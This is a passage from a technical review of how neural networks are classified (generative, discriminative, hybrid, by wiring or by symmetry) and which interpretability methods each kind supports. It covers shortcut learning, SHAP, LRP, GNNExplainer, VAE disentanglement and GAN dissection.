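The generators differed from the classifiers in size, data and wiring as well as in objective, and Jaini and colleagues found evidence that noise, which hides fine texture more than outlines, also contributes to shape bias. When they added diffusion-style noise to the photographs used to train and test a ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78% without a generative objective, though its accuracy on unusual images fell from 56% to 43%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result by Wolff and colleagues, who partly reproduced the apparent advantages of generative models by blurring the inputs to a discriminative one. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because Parti builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise.

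Chang Ortega and colleagues separated the objective from the wiring. They trained joint energy-based models of one fixed architecture at eleven settings of a weight α, from purely discriminative at 0 to purely generative at 1:

L = α · (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D

L_D is the average of log p(y|x), L_G is the average of log p(x), and the ratio of gradient sizes keeps either term from dominating the other. Shape bias rose with α and came close to 70% in the best mixed models, so the objective itself affects shape bias, although these models still scored below the large image generators. The proposed explanation is that a patch of texture is often enough to predict a label, whereas a model of whole images has to account for their overall structure.

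They also compared the models with people on five other tests, and neither the purely generative nor the purely discriminative model did best on any of the six. They used one test to recheck an earlier finding that a generative network predicted human judgements of gloss better than a discriminative one. When the models had the same wiring, the purely discriminative model did better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture beat both, so differences in wiring probably explain much of the original result.

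The investigators also compared attribution maps with maps of the regions that people had clicked on as informative. At α = 0 the attribution maps were diffuse and fragmented, at 0.3 they concentrated on the parts of the object that people had marked, and at higher values they lost focus again. Agreement with people does not prove that a map is faithful to the network, but the attribution maps of networks with identical wiring looked different because their objectives differed.

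A generative objective may also discourage shortcuts, such as recognising a car by the tarmac around it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on five standard datasets that contain misleading cues. In CelebA, for example, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can do well by detecting gender, and its accuracy on blond men shows how much it depends on that shortcut. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hardest group or in new conditions. The middle column gives the best result from four discriminative methods, three of them designed to counter shortcuts.

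| Test | Standard discriminative | Best discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds against misleading backgrounds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA: hair colour | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon: tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW: satellite images from new dates, worst region | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

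The generative classifier did best in every row, though by only half a point on CelebA. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how training continues once a shortcut works. A discriminative classifier that already labels most examples correctly has little loss left on them, so the gradient that could teach it the real feature fades. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, and its gradient did not fade in their measurements on the comments.

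Their analysis of artificial data shows when generative classifiers lose this advantage. Each example has one reliable feature, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand features of noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, put almost no weight on the shortcut after training on 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had trained on thousands. But when the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and difficult examples. Generative classifiers seem to favour whichever feature varies least for a given label, which helps only if that feature is the reliable one.

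In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) report contrary results. They compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a model that uses the same text encoder and is trained to match images with captions. Changing the backgrounds of photographs reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's. The diffusion classifier also relied more on the size of objects and their order in the caption.

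The diffusion classifier did better than OpenCLIP at assigning properties to the right object, but not in every category. Given an image of two fruits in their natural colours, it identified the colour of one correctly 21% of the time and gave the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 11% and 87% for OpenCLIP. Fathi and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier confuses objects less in every category. But for materials and textures it was right in only 8% of cases, against 26% for OpenCLIP, so its confusion score there was lower partly because it failed to recognise the material at all.

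The two studies' findings on backgrounds contrast sharply, since backgrounds are also the shortcut in Waterbirds. One possible reason is that denoising error accumulates over the whole image, and the background often covers most of it. The studies also differ in design, as Li and colleagues trained all their classifiers on the same data, whereas Fathi and colleagues compared two already trained systems that differed in architecture and training. Li and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence about the effect of the training objective, but Fathi and colleagues' results show that we can't assume any particular generative classifier will ignore backgrounds.

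### Language models before and after fine-tuning

The image experiments by Li and colleagues don't rule out architecture as an explanation for their results. The generative classifier was a diffusion network with 395 million parameters, and the smallest discriminative one was a ResNet-50 with 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the architectures still differed. Their text experiment removes that difference, because a generative and a discriminative text classifier can have exactly the same architecture.

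A language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To build a generative classifier, the researchers put a label token before each comment, so the network learned the log probability of the comment x given the label y, log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y). To classify a comment, they ran the network once with each label and chose the label that made the words most probable. They also trained the same architecture as a standard discriminative classifier. In a third version, they moved the label token to the end, so the network learned to predict both the words, p(x), and the label given the words, p(y|x).

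| What the network learned | Accuracy on ordinary comments | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Modelling the words in addition to the labels (the middle row) made almost no difference. Modelling the words given the label mattered, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by more than eleven points. Adding p(x) did change what the classifier relied on in the image experiments of Chang Ortega and colleagues, but those experiments measured something different and added p(x) in a different way. In a joint energy-based model, the same few scores define both p(x) and p(y|x), while the language model predicts words and labels in separate steps and may be able to keep the two tasks separate.

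Wiring also mattered. A larger transformer in which each word can also draw on later words reached 53.3% on the worst group with the same kind of discriminative objective, compared with 35.7% for the language model. Neither the wiring nor the objective alone would have been enough to predict these results well.

Commercial language models change class as they go through several stages of training. After pretraining on large amounts of text, such a model is generative by any definition. If developers then add a layer for labels and train the network to detect toxic comments, it becomes a hybrid in Deng's sense, like a classifier that started from a deep belief network. If they instead train it to follow instructions by showing it requests with good answers, it learns p(answer | request), which has the form of a discriminative model with a whole text in place of a label. Li and colleagues likewise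 classify language models' current approach to sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning as discriminative. But the model still produces text and assigns a probability to any text, so most people would call it generative.

All three labels reasonably describe an instruction-following model, but none shows which stage of training produced a given behaviour. An investigator would learn more from a list of the training stages, with the data and objective of each.

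### What "hybrid" can mean

"Hybrid" is the least informative of the three labels, because writers use it for at least six arrangements.

| Who uses it | What the hybrid combines | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Deng, strictly | A generative model and a discriminative goal | Something about how the weights arose |
| Ben Hamida and colleagues | Generative and discriminative parts, as in an adversarial pair | There may be two networks to examine |
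| Grathwohl and colleagues | Two objectives for one set of scores | The scores also define a density |
| Sarker | Two or more models, such as a convolutional network and a recurrent one | There is a point where one passes its results to the next |
| Speech engineers | A neural network and a hidden Markov model | Part of the system is not a neural network |
| Engineers of current language models | Attention layers and recurrent or state-space layers | Different layers need different tools |

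The last arrangement is the mixed-layer model, which interleaves attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers throughout a single stack. Attention layers let each position in a text draw directly on other positions, while recurrent and state-space layers compress what came before into a memory of fixed size. The most similar older hybrid is Sarker's combination of a convolutional and a recurrent network, in which one complete network typically feeds another.

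A mixed-layer model that predicts the next word is generative in Deng's scheme, not hybrid. Replacing its recurrent layers with attention layers would not change its class, but it would change what researchers can inspect. The engineers' sense of "hybrid", a model that mixes layer types, is therefore more useful than Deng's for choosing interpretability tools.

### Sorting by wiring or by symmetry

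Classifying networks by their wiring answers the objection to Deng's scheme. This approach groups networks by their operations and connections, as fully connected, convolutional, recurrent or attention-based, so a network's class indicates whether an investigator will find a feature map, a hidden state or an attention pattern. Some networks still fit more than one class, such as the many diffusion models that combine convolution with attention. Classifying layers instead of whole networks resolves most of these cases.

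Geometric deep learning, a research programme that draws on the mathematics of symmetry, sorts layers more abstractly, by how their outputs respond to symmetries. A symmetry here is a change to the input, such as shifting a photograph sideways, that has a predictable effect on the output. A layer f is equivariant to a change T when f(Tx) = Tf(x), so that the output changes in the same way as the input. It is invariant when f(Tx) = f(x), so that the output does not change.

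If a layer subtracts from each number in a row the number to its left, it turns (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 5, −5, 0, 0). Moving the 5 one place to the right moves the output pattern one place too, giving (0, 0, 0, 5, −5, 0). This layer is a small convolution, and it is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same weights everywhere. The toy classifier's first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so it may respond differently when the cat in an image shifts.

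Other layers have other symmetries. An attention layer without information about word order is equivariant to reordering, so shuffling the words shuffles its outputs in the same way. Graph networks, which process items joined by links, give the same results for any numbering of the items. A recurrent layer applies the same rule at every step, so it treats early and late parts of a sequence alike, apart from the effect of its starting state.

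Classifying networks by symmetry can separate ones that share a name, such as convolutional networks. Early convolutional networks for speech reused their weights along the time axis of a spectrogram. Deng reports that engineers later got better results by reusing them along the frequency axis, which suits a sound that moves up or down in pitch. Ben Hamida and colleagues use a convolutional network that slides its filters over satellite images in three directions, two across the ground and one through the wavelengths of light. To work out what a unit responds to, an investigator needs to know which shifts its layer treats alike.

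The symmetries of real networks are often only approximate. Convolutional networks treat the edges of an image differently from its middle, and many skip positions to save computation, so a shift by one pixel may not produce a matching shift in the output. Designers usually give transformers information about word order because the order matters. Symmetries also provide no information about the training objective, since all eleven joint energy-based models that Chang Ortega and colleagues trained had the same built-in symmetries.

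## What each interpretability method requires of a network

An investigator could use a classification of networks to look up which internal parts her network's class has, and then rule out the interpretability methods that depend on parts her network lacks. This requires knowing what each method uses. Published surveys of interpretability help only partly, because many record where researchers have tried a method rather than what it requires.

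### Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) divides methods for explaining trained models into two groups. Model-agnostic methods work on any model, regardless of its internal workings, while model-specific methods suit one kind of model and do not carry over directly to others.

Occlusion is model-agnostic, and so is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME divides a photograph into patches, makes many copies with different patches hidden, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results by choosing weights v that minimise

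∫ [f(ξ) − vᵀξ]² dpₓ(ξ)

Here ξ is an altered copy, f(ξ) is the network's score for it, and pₓ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original photograph x. The fitted weights show which patches raised or lowered the score for copies similar to x.

SHAP, another model-agnostic method, approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the n parts of the input, and v(S) is the network's score when only the parts in S are visible. The share of part i is

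φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts. Suppose the toy classifier gives "car" a score of 10 when it can see both wheels and tarmac, 4 with only the wheels, 2 with only the tarmac, and 0 with neither. Occlusion credits the wheels with 10 − 2 = 8 and the tarmac with 10 − 4 = 6, which adds up to more than the whole score because it counts their joint effect twice. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the parts could appear. The wheels add 4 if they come first and 8 if they come second, so their share is 6. The tarmac's share is 4, and the two add up to 10. The drawback is cost, because 20 patches already have more than a million subsets. SHAP therefore tries only a sample of them.

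Even these methods need a single number to explain, such as a classifier's score, and a generated image does not provide one. The investigator also needs a way to remove part of the input. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for language models, that it is unclear what should replace a removed feature. If a black patch covers part of a photograph, for example, the network may respond to the patch itself. Samek and colleagues mention one remedy, filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model.

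The two groups overlap in practice. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify several gradient-based methods as model-agnostic, including influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. These methods do not work directly on a decision tree, because its output jumps from one value to another and so has no useful gradient. Conversely, the survey discusses occlusion under convolutional networks, although occlusion works on any model that produces a score.

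*Survey on Explainable AI* (Abusitta, Li and Fung, 2024) adds a third category, "model-semi-agnostic", for methods that work on some models but not all. This is more accurate, but the category is so broad that readers learn little about a method from the label. Integrated gradients would belong there because it needs a differentiable network, a requirement that excludes almost no deep networks. Class activation maps would also belong there, but they need a grid of features tied to regions of an image, a requirement that excludes most kinds of deep network. Stating each method's requirement is more useful than applying this label.

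### What an investigator gains from more access

If occlusion works on everything, one might wonder why anyone uses a method with stricter requirements. One reason is speed, as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shows. LRP starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. For layers that add up weighted inputs and set negative sums to zero, one version of the rule is

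Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)] Rₖ

Rₖ is the share of unit k, aⱼ is the activation of a unit j that feeds it, and wⱼₖ is the weight between them. The term wⱼₖ⁺ equals wⱼₖ if the weight is positive and zero otherwise, so a larger γ favours inputs that raised the unit's activation.

Suppose a unit has a share of 4 to pass down to two inputs. One input had an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributed 6. The other had an activation of 1 and a weight of −2, so it contributed −2. With γ = 0, the inputs receive those amounts. With γ = 1, the contributions in the formula become 12 and −2, and the inputs receive 4.8 and −0.8. Both pairs add up to 4, so the method redistributes the score without changing the total, apart from what the constants in each layer absorb.

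Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) requires a rule for dividing credit among the inputs to each operation in the network. Fully connected and convolutional layers can share a rule because both add up weighted inputs. A long short-term memory network also multiplies activations together, and it is less obvious how to divide the credit for a product. Researchers have extended LRP to these networks and to attention by writing additional rules.

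Samek and colleagues compared the speed of three methods on the image classifier VGG-16. LRP produced 204 explanations per second, integrated gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4. Occlusion is slow because it covers part of the image with a patch and requires a new run of the network for each position of the patch. They moved a 32-pixel-wide patch in steps of 16 pixels, which takes about 170 runs for a 224-by-224-pixel image. Halving the step would roughly quadruple the number of runs. LRP takes about three times as long as running the network once.

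Occlusion did better on simplicity. Samek and colleagues used the file size of the compressed heatmap to estimate how much a person would have to take in. For VGG-16, the files averaged about 700 bytes for occlusion, 1,800 for LRP and 5,800 for integrated gradients. File size is a crude measure of how easy a heatmap is to understand, but the heatmaps did differ as the sizes suggest, since occlusion marked broad regions while integrated gradients gave every pixel a value.

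A method can also work poorly on a network that meets its requirements. The same researchers tested the heatmaps by removing pixels in order of importance and tracking how the network's score fell. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although both are convolutional networks. The researchers attribute this to the way the two networks shrink their feature maps, which VGG-16 does in separate pooling steps and ResNet-50 does by skipping positions during convolution. With integrated gradients, removing only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels from a photograph of a dog eliminated most of the score, but the photograph looked almost unchanged to a person. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern the network used to recognise the dog.

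### Methods and their requirements

Several methods depend on parts that only some networks have. A latent variable is a compact code from which a generative network produces its output. Adversarial generators and variational autoencoders both use one. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder trained so that people can generate new data by sampling codes. The residual stream is a vector at each position in a text, to which each layer in turn adds its results. A router selects a few of the many small sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts layer to process each token.

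| Method | What the network must supply | Where an investigator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | A score for each altered input | Any network with a score to explain |
| Integrated gradients, feature visualisation by optimisation | Gradients with respect to the input | Almost any deep network; in text models they reach the vectors that stand for words, not the words themselves |
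| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Activations and weights in every layer, with a rule for each operation | Fully connected and convolutional networks; others with extra rules |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching | Activations to record and, for patching, to overwrite | Almost any deep network |
| Class activation maps | Spatial feature maps | Convolutional networks |
| Attention maps | Attention patterns | Transformers, and attention layers in other networks |
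| Decoding a prediction after each layer | A residual stream | Transformers, and many state-space and mixed-layer models |
| Following a memory from step to step | A hidden state | Recurrent and state-space models |
| Changing the code behind a generated image | A latent variable | Variational autoencoders and adversarial generators |
| Counting which experts process which tokens | A router | Networks with mixture-of-experts layers |
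| GNNExplainer | Links that the investigator can weaken, and gradients | Graph neural networks |

Most of the requirements in the middle column concern how a network's parts are connected. The training objective clearly matters only for the latent variable requirement, and even there, being classed as generative doesn't reliably indicate that a network meets it. An ordinary language model, for example, is generative but has no single latent code for the whole text.

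The table also assumes that the investigator has the network's weights. Without them, she may be limited to the methods in the first row, even if the system is a transformer and therefore has attention patterns.

### Graph neural networks and GNNExplainer

An interpretability method can run without difficulty and still leave out half of the input, as can happen with graph neural networks. When a graph network processes a molecule, its input consists of a list of features for each atom and an adjacency matrix A, which records the bonds between atoms. In most networks the input enters at the first layer, but Samek and colleagues point out that a graph network uses the adjacency matrix again at every layer.

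In a simple graph network, each layer adds an atom's values to those of its neighbours, applies learned weights W, and sets negative results to zero:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = max(0, A H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the atoms' values at layer l, and A counts each atom as its own neighbour. For example, suppose three atoms form a chain, P–Q–R, where only R has a feature, with the value 1, and all the weights are 1. The atoms' values start at (0, 0, 1), become (0, 1, 1) after one layer, and become (1, 2, 2) after two. P's final value of 1 comes entirely from R, through Q.

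A heatmap of the atoms' features gives R all the credit for P's value, since setting R's feature to 0 makes P's value 0. Q gets no credit because its feature was already 0. The heatmap is correct but omits the bonds, even though cutting either P–Q or Q–R would also reduce P's value to 0. A chemist who asks why a network labelled a molecule toxic may be looking for a group of atoms bonded in a certain way, which such a heatmap cannot show.

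One remedy is to apply occlusion to the bonds, cutting them one at a time. But suppose a fourth atom, S, is bonded to both P and R, so there are two routes from R to P. P's value is now 2. If the network labels P positive when its value exceeds 0.5, cutting any one bond lowers the value to 1 but doesn't change the label. None of the four bonds seems to matter if we look only at the label.

GNNExplainer looks for a small set of links that is enough to preserve the prediction. It multiplies every link by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, keeps the network's own weights frozen, and trains these numbers to minimise a quantity which in simplified form is

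−log p(ŷ | A ⊙ M, X) + λ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ŷ is the network's original prediction, X holds the features, and M holds the adjustable numbers. The first term penalises any loss of confidence in the original prediction, and the second penalises links that remain. The links that keep high values are the explanation, and a similar mask can select features. In the four-atom example, a single route from R to P is enough for the positive label, so the method could return only one of the two routes. Its result is therefore better read as one sufficient explanation than as a complete account.

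GNNExplainer also shares a weakness with occlusion. A half-strength bond, like a black patch, may resemble nothing in the training data, so the network's response to it can be misleading.

GNN-LRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, scores whole walks through the graph, such as the one from R to Q to P. Each layer uses the adjacency matrix, so the same link can have a different role in each layer. A walk records the order of the steps, which GNNExplainer's single number per link does not.

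Ordinary gradient methods can be useful for graph networks, because an investigator can compute gradients for the entries of the adjacency matrix as well as for the features. It is a mistake to treat the features as the whole input, as one can with an image. To avoid it, she has to know how the graph enters the computation, which she cannot learn just from knowing that the network is differentiable.

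### How surveys have organised the methods

The first large surveys of the field mostly organised methods by purpose. In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) ask six questions about each piece of work: why, who, what, how, when and where. For example, model developers (who) might examine the activations of a convolutional network (what) after training (when) to interpret what it has learned (why). Architecture is only part of the "what". Sorting by it would not have separated the literature very well, since most of the work then concerned convolutional networks and images. Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, also sort by purpose, into understanding, debugging and refining a model. They report that visual tools mostly supported basic architectures such as convolutional and recurrent networks.

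*A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering* (Garcia, Telea and colleagues, 2018) gives architecture a larger role. It sorts more than 40 papers into nine combinations of three tasks (showing a network's structure, analysing its training and understanding its features) and three architectures (feedforward, convolutional and recurrent). An investigator with a recurrent network can see what others have tried on similar networks, but a combination with few or no papers could mean either that a method is unsuitable or that nobody has tried it.

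The same ambiguity affects the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who divide the deep learning literature into multilayer, convolutional and recurrent networks. They found few methods for recurrent networks and consider convolutional ones easier to explain, partly because people are good at understanding images. That reason concerns the data and the audience more than the architecture, and it would not apply to a convolutional network that processes sound. They also use the heading "hybrid" for methods that combine a neural network with a transparent model such as a decision tree, which is another sense of the word, unrelated to Deng's.

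Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, separates convolutional from recurrent networks only when discussing what a network has learned. For explaining decisions, the survey mainly distinguishes methods that compare inputs with outputs from methods that use the mathematics inside the network. This matches the table of requirements fairly well, since wiring matters more there for methods that examine a particular internal part.

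Zhang and colleagues classify interpretability methods along three dimensions, none of which is architecture. The first is whether a method explains an already trained network or changes the network to make it more interpretable. The second is the form of the explanation, which can be examples, attribution, the meaning of hidden units, or logical rules. The third is how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers, from a single prediction to the whole model. These distinctions are useful, but the scheme can omit architecture partly because the survey covers a narrow range of architectures. It leaves out generative adversarial networks and rarely covers recurrent ones.

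Later surveys have continued in both directions. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses the four dimensions of intent, object, presentation and methodology. Palikhe and colleagues organise methods by architecture, and explicitly offer their scheme as guidance for choosing a method. They divide transformer language models into three kinds:

- Encoder-only models, such as BERT, let each word draw on the words before and after it. Engineers train them to fill in hidden words.
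- Decoder-only models, such as GPT-4, let each word draw only on earlier ones and learn to predict the next.
- Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, read a text with one part and write a new one with another, which consults the first part through a mechanism called cross-attention.

The summary lists eight methods for each kind of model. Some placements follow from the architecture, since methods that trace cross-attention need a model that has it, but others seem to have no such basis. LIME is listed only under encoder-only models, although it needs access only to a model's outputs. Probing is listed under encoder-only and encoder-decoder models but not under decoder-only models, although probes can read their activations too.

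The scheme also pairs each kind of wiring with its usual training objective, so it cannot test claims about the objective alone. For example, Palikhe and colleagues argue that attribution suits encoder-only models particularly well because learning to fill in hidden words gives them stable representations. For decoder-only models, the list includes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model must be able to write coherent steps, which depends heavily on training. The steps may also be convincing without reflecting the computation that produced the answer, a risk that Palikhe and colleagues raise for language model explanations in general.

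### Generative, discriminative and hybrid classes in the surveys

None of these surveys chooses methods by Deng's three classes, and perhaps no survey does. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It divides the field's history into four eras, none of them hybrid: traditional machine learning until 2009, deep learning until 2016, "discriminative foundation models" until 2021, and "generative large language models" from 2022.

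The last two labels refer to periods, although they resemble Deng's. GPT-2, for example, is a generative language model, but it appeared in 2019, in the middle of the discriminative era. Sun and colleagues say that the newest models need new methods partly because their developers often restrict direct access to them. Access depends on how a company releases a model, so a discriminative model available only through a web service would present the same difficulty.

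Research on generative models alone does not produce a set of methods that matches that class either. *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025), a review of engineering uses, separates local explanations of one result from global or mechanistic explanations of the whole model. The local methods often come from earlier work on deep networks, and the review gives SHAP as an example. *PXGen* (2025) introduces a method for generative models that treats them as black boxes, so it can explain adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. The method is specific to a class defined by training objective but works with any architecture within that class. The usual division into model-specific and model-agnostic methods does not allow for this combination.

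Knowing that a network is generative may help an investigator choose a question more than it helps her choose a tool. Choo and Liu observe that a standard classification problem has a unique answer, while a generative model can have many acceptable ones. When a classifier labels a photograph "cat", she can ask which pixels raised the score for "cat". When a generator produces a picture of a cat from random numbers, there may be no input image to highlight, so she has to ask how changing the numbers would change the picture.

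## Generative models: samples, latent variables and denoising steps

An image classifier turns a photograph into a few scores, whereas a generative model of photographs can produce photographs. Depending on its design, the generative model may represent each photograph with a compact code or produce it through a long series of noisy intermediate versions. The generated photographs, codes and intermediate versions might justify Deng's remark that deep probabilistic models are "easier to interpret". But a deep generator also has layers of hidden units, and these may be no easier to interpret than a classifier's.

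### Running a model freely

An investigator can run a generative model without an input and look at what it produces. To sample from a deep belief network, she sets the units of the top two layers at random, then repeatedly resamples each of these layers given the other. Once the states have settled into probable patterns, one pass down through the remaining layers produces an image. If the top layers include a unit for each label, she can hold the "car" unit on throughout to see what the network has learned about cars. She can also pass a real photograph up to the third layer and back down to see what is lost. Adversarial generators and variational autoencoders are quicker to sample because they turn a random code into an image in one pass.

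Classifiers have no direct equivalent, and the closest method, feature visualisation, sometimes uses a generator too. Shahroudnejad describes a version that adjusts the generator's latent code rather than the pixels until a unit in the classifier responds strongly. The images look realistic, but some of that realism comes from the generator.

Samples can reveal associations that a classifier's scores would not show. If every generated car stands on tarmac, the model has probably learned to associate cars with tarmac. But rare outputs are easy to miss. A model that produces a disturbing image once in 10,000 samples has about a 90% chance of producing none in the first 1,000. Samples also can't show which part of the network produced the tarmac, because they are only outputs.

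### Latent variables and what they stand for

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a photograph x into a probability distribution over codes z, usually by giving a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and the decoder turns a code into an image. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the photograph. The second penalises differences between the encoder's distribution q(z|x) and a fixed distribution p(z), whose coordinates are usually independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The second term's weight, β, is 1 in the original version and adjustable in a variant called the β-VAE.

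The standard way to inspect such a code is a latent traversal. The investigator encodes a photograph of a car, keeps nine of the code's ten coordinates fixed, moves the tenth from −3 to 3 in small steps, and decodes the result at each step. If the car turns while its colour and size stay the same, she might label the coordinate "orientation". She can choose the range from p(z), since about 99.7% of values drawn from it lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder has had hardly any training on a value such as 6.

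Researchers usually call a code disentangled if each coordinate corresponds to one factor of variation, such as orientation or colour, though they have not agreed on a single definition. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such codes from images alone, which many had hoped networks could do, is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data.

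The reason is easiest to see with two coordinates. Suppose that z₁ controls the size of a car and z₂ its brightness, and define a new code:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

If z₁ and z₂ are independent and normal with variance 1, so are u₁ and u₂. A decoder that first converts u back into z and then draws the car will produce the same images with the same probabilities. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both z₁ and z₂ by 0.71, so the car becomes both larger and brighter. Training uses only the images, which give no reason to prefer z over u.

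The theorem extends this beyond rotations of normal variables. Any code with at least two independent coordinates can be recoded in infinitely many ways that make every new coordinate depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. The independence of the coordinates of p(z) is therefore not enough to identify the right axes in a variational autoencoder. The axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary for a similar reason.

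Real training might still find good codes, because network architectures and real data are not arbitrary. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven datasets with known factors of variation, using six strengths of each variant's extra penalty and 50 random starting points for each strength. The resulting 12,600 models all had the same convolutional architecture and a code of ten coordinates. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of variant. Some models learned good codes, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true factors, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. They also found no evidence that disentangled codes reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

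Measuring disentanglement was also a problem. The variants mostly made the coordinates of sampled codes uncorrelated. But researchers usually take the encoder's mean as the code, and the mean's coordinates were often correlated, generally more so under a stronger penalty. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the work, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always identify the same codes as good.

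Latent traversals can be useful despite these results. Someone who compares traversals from 50 models and keeps the model whose coordinates look meaningful may find a good code, but only by using her own judgement in place of the missing labels. The designers of the speech models that seem to have influenced Deng's view avoided the problem by choosing the meaning of a hidden layer beforehand, which is the kind of assumption the theorem shows is necessary.

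### Dissecting an image generator

An adversarial generator turns its input code into a picture through hidden layers much like those of a classifier. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined these layers in Progressive GANs, which are convolutional generators, using scenes such as kitchens, bedrooms and churches.

They split the generator at a chosen layer, so that r = h(z) and x = f(r), where r is the layer's activations and x is the picture. The later layers produce the picture from r alone, so r must contain the information about every visible object. A probe would be useful for finding out whether a classifier's layer still contains information about a tree in the background. That test is unnecessary for a generator when the tree is visible in its output, so the researchers asked instead whether a small group of units controls the tree.

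The first stage, dissection, looks for units whose activity matches an object. The program stretches a unit's feature map to the size of the picture and marks the area where the activation exceeds a threshold. A separate network, trained to outline objects in photographs, marks the pixels that belong to trees. The program then measures how well the two areas match over many pictures:

IoU = (area marked by both) / (area marked by either)

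This measure, called intersection over union, is 200/500 = 0.4 if the unit marks 300 pixels, the tree covers 400, and 200 pixels are in both areas. One unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint. To count as an object detector, a unit needed a score of only 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 75%.

In a network that generates images of living rooms, almost no units in the first convolutional layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. Image classifiers have roughly the opposite order, with edges in early layers and objects in later ones, as one would expect from networks that start with pixels.

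Many units had no clear meaning to people either. In layer 4 of the living-room generator, at least half of people's descriptions shared a word for only 201 of the 512 units. The automatic method labelled 154 of those 201, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. The method missed some patterns that people can see. One unit responded consistently to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, but the outlining network had no label for them.

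A match does not show that the unit produces the object. The second stage therefore intervenes by setting a group of units to zero (ablation) or to a fixed high value typical of the object (insertion). The average causal effect of the group on an object such as a tree is

δ = E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)]

where s measures how much of the object appears, xᵢ is the picture after insertion and xₐ the picture after ablation. Objects tend to depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and trained the strengths to maximise δ, with a penalty on their overall size. GNNExplainer finds important links in much the same way.

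In a generator of conference room images, ablating a group of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which group was ablated. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove when the generator has learned that they are less optional in a scene, since a conference room is more or less defined by its chairs. The experiment does not rule out the simpler possibility that the generator represents chairs with more than 20 units.

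Insertion showed that context matters too. Setting the same 20 door units to the same values produced doors of different sizes, styles and orientations to suit each church. The units worked best in plausible places, such as on brickwork or where there was already a window. They produced nothing in the sky or on a tree, so later layers must suppress the signal. The researchers list how this happens among the questions their method leaves open.

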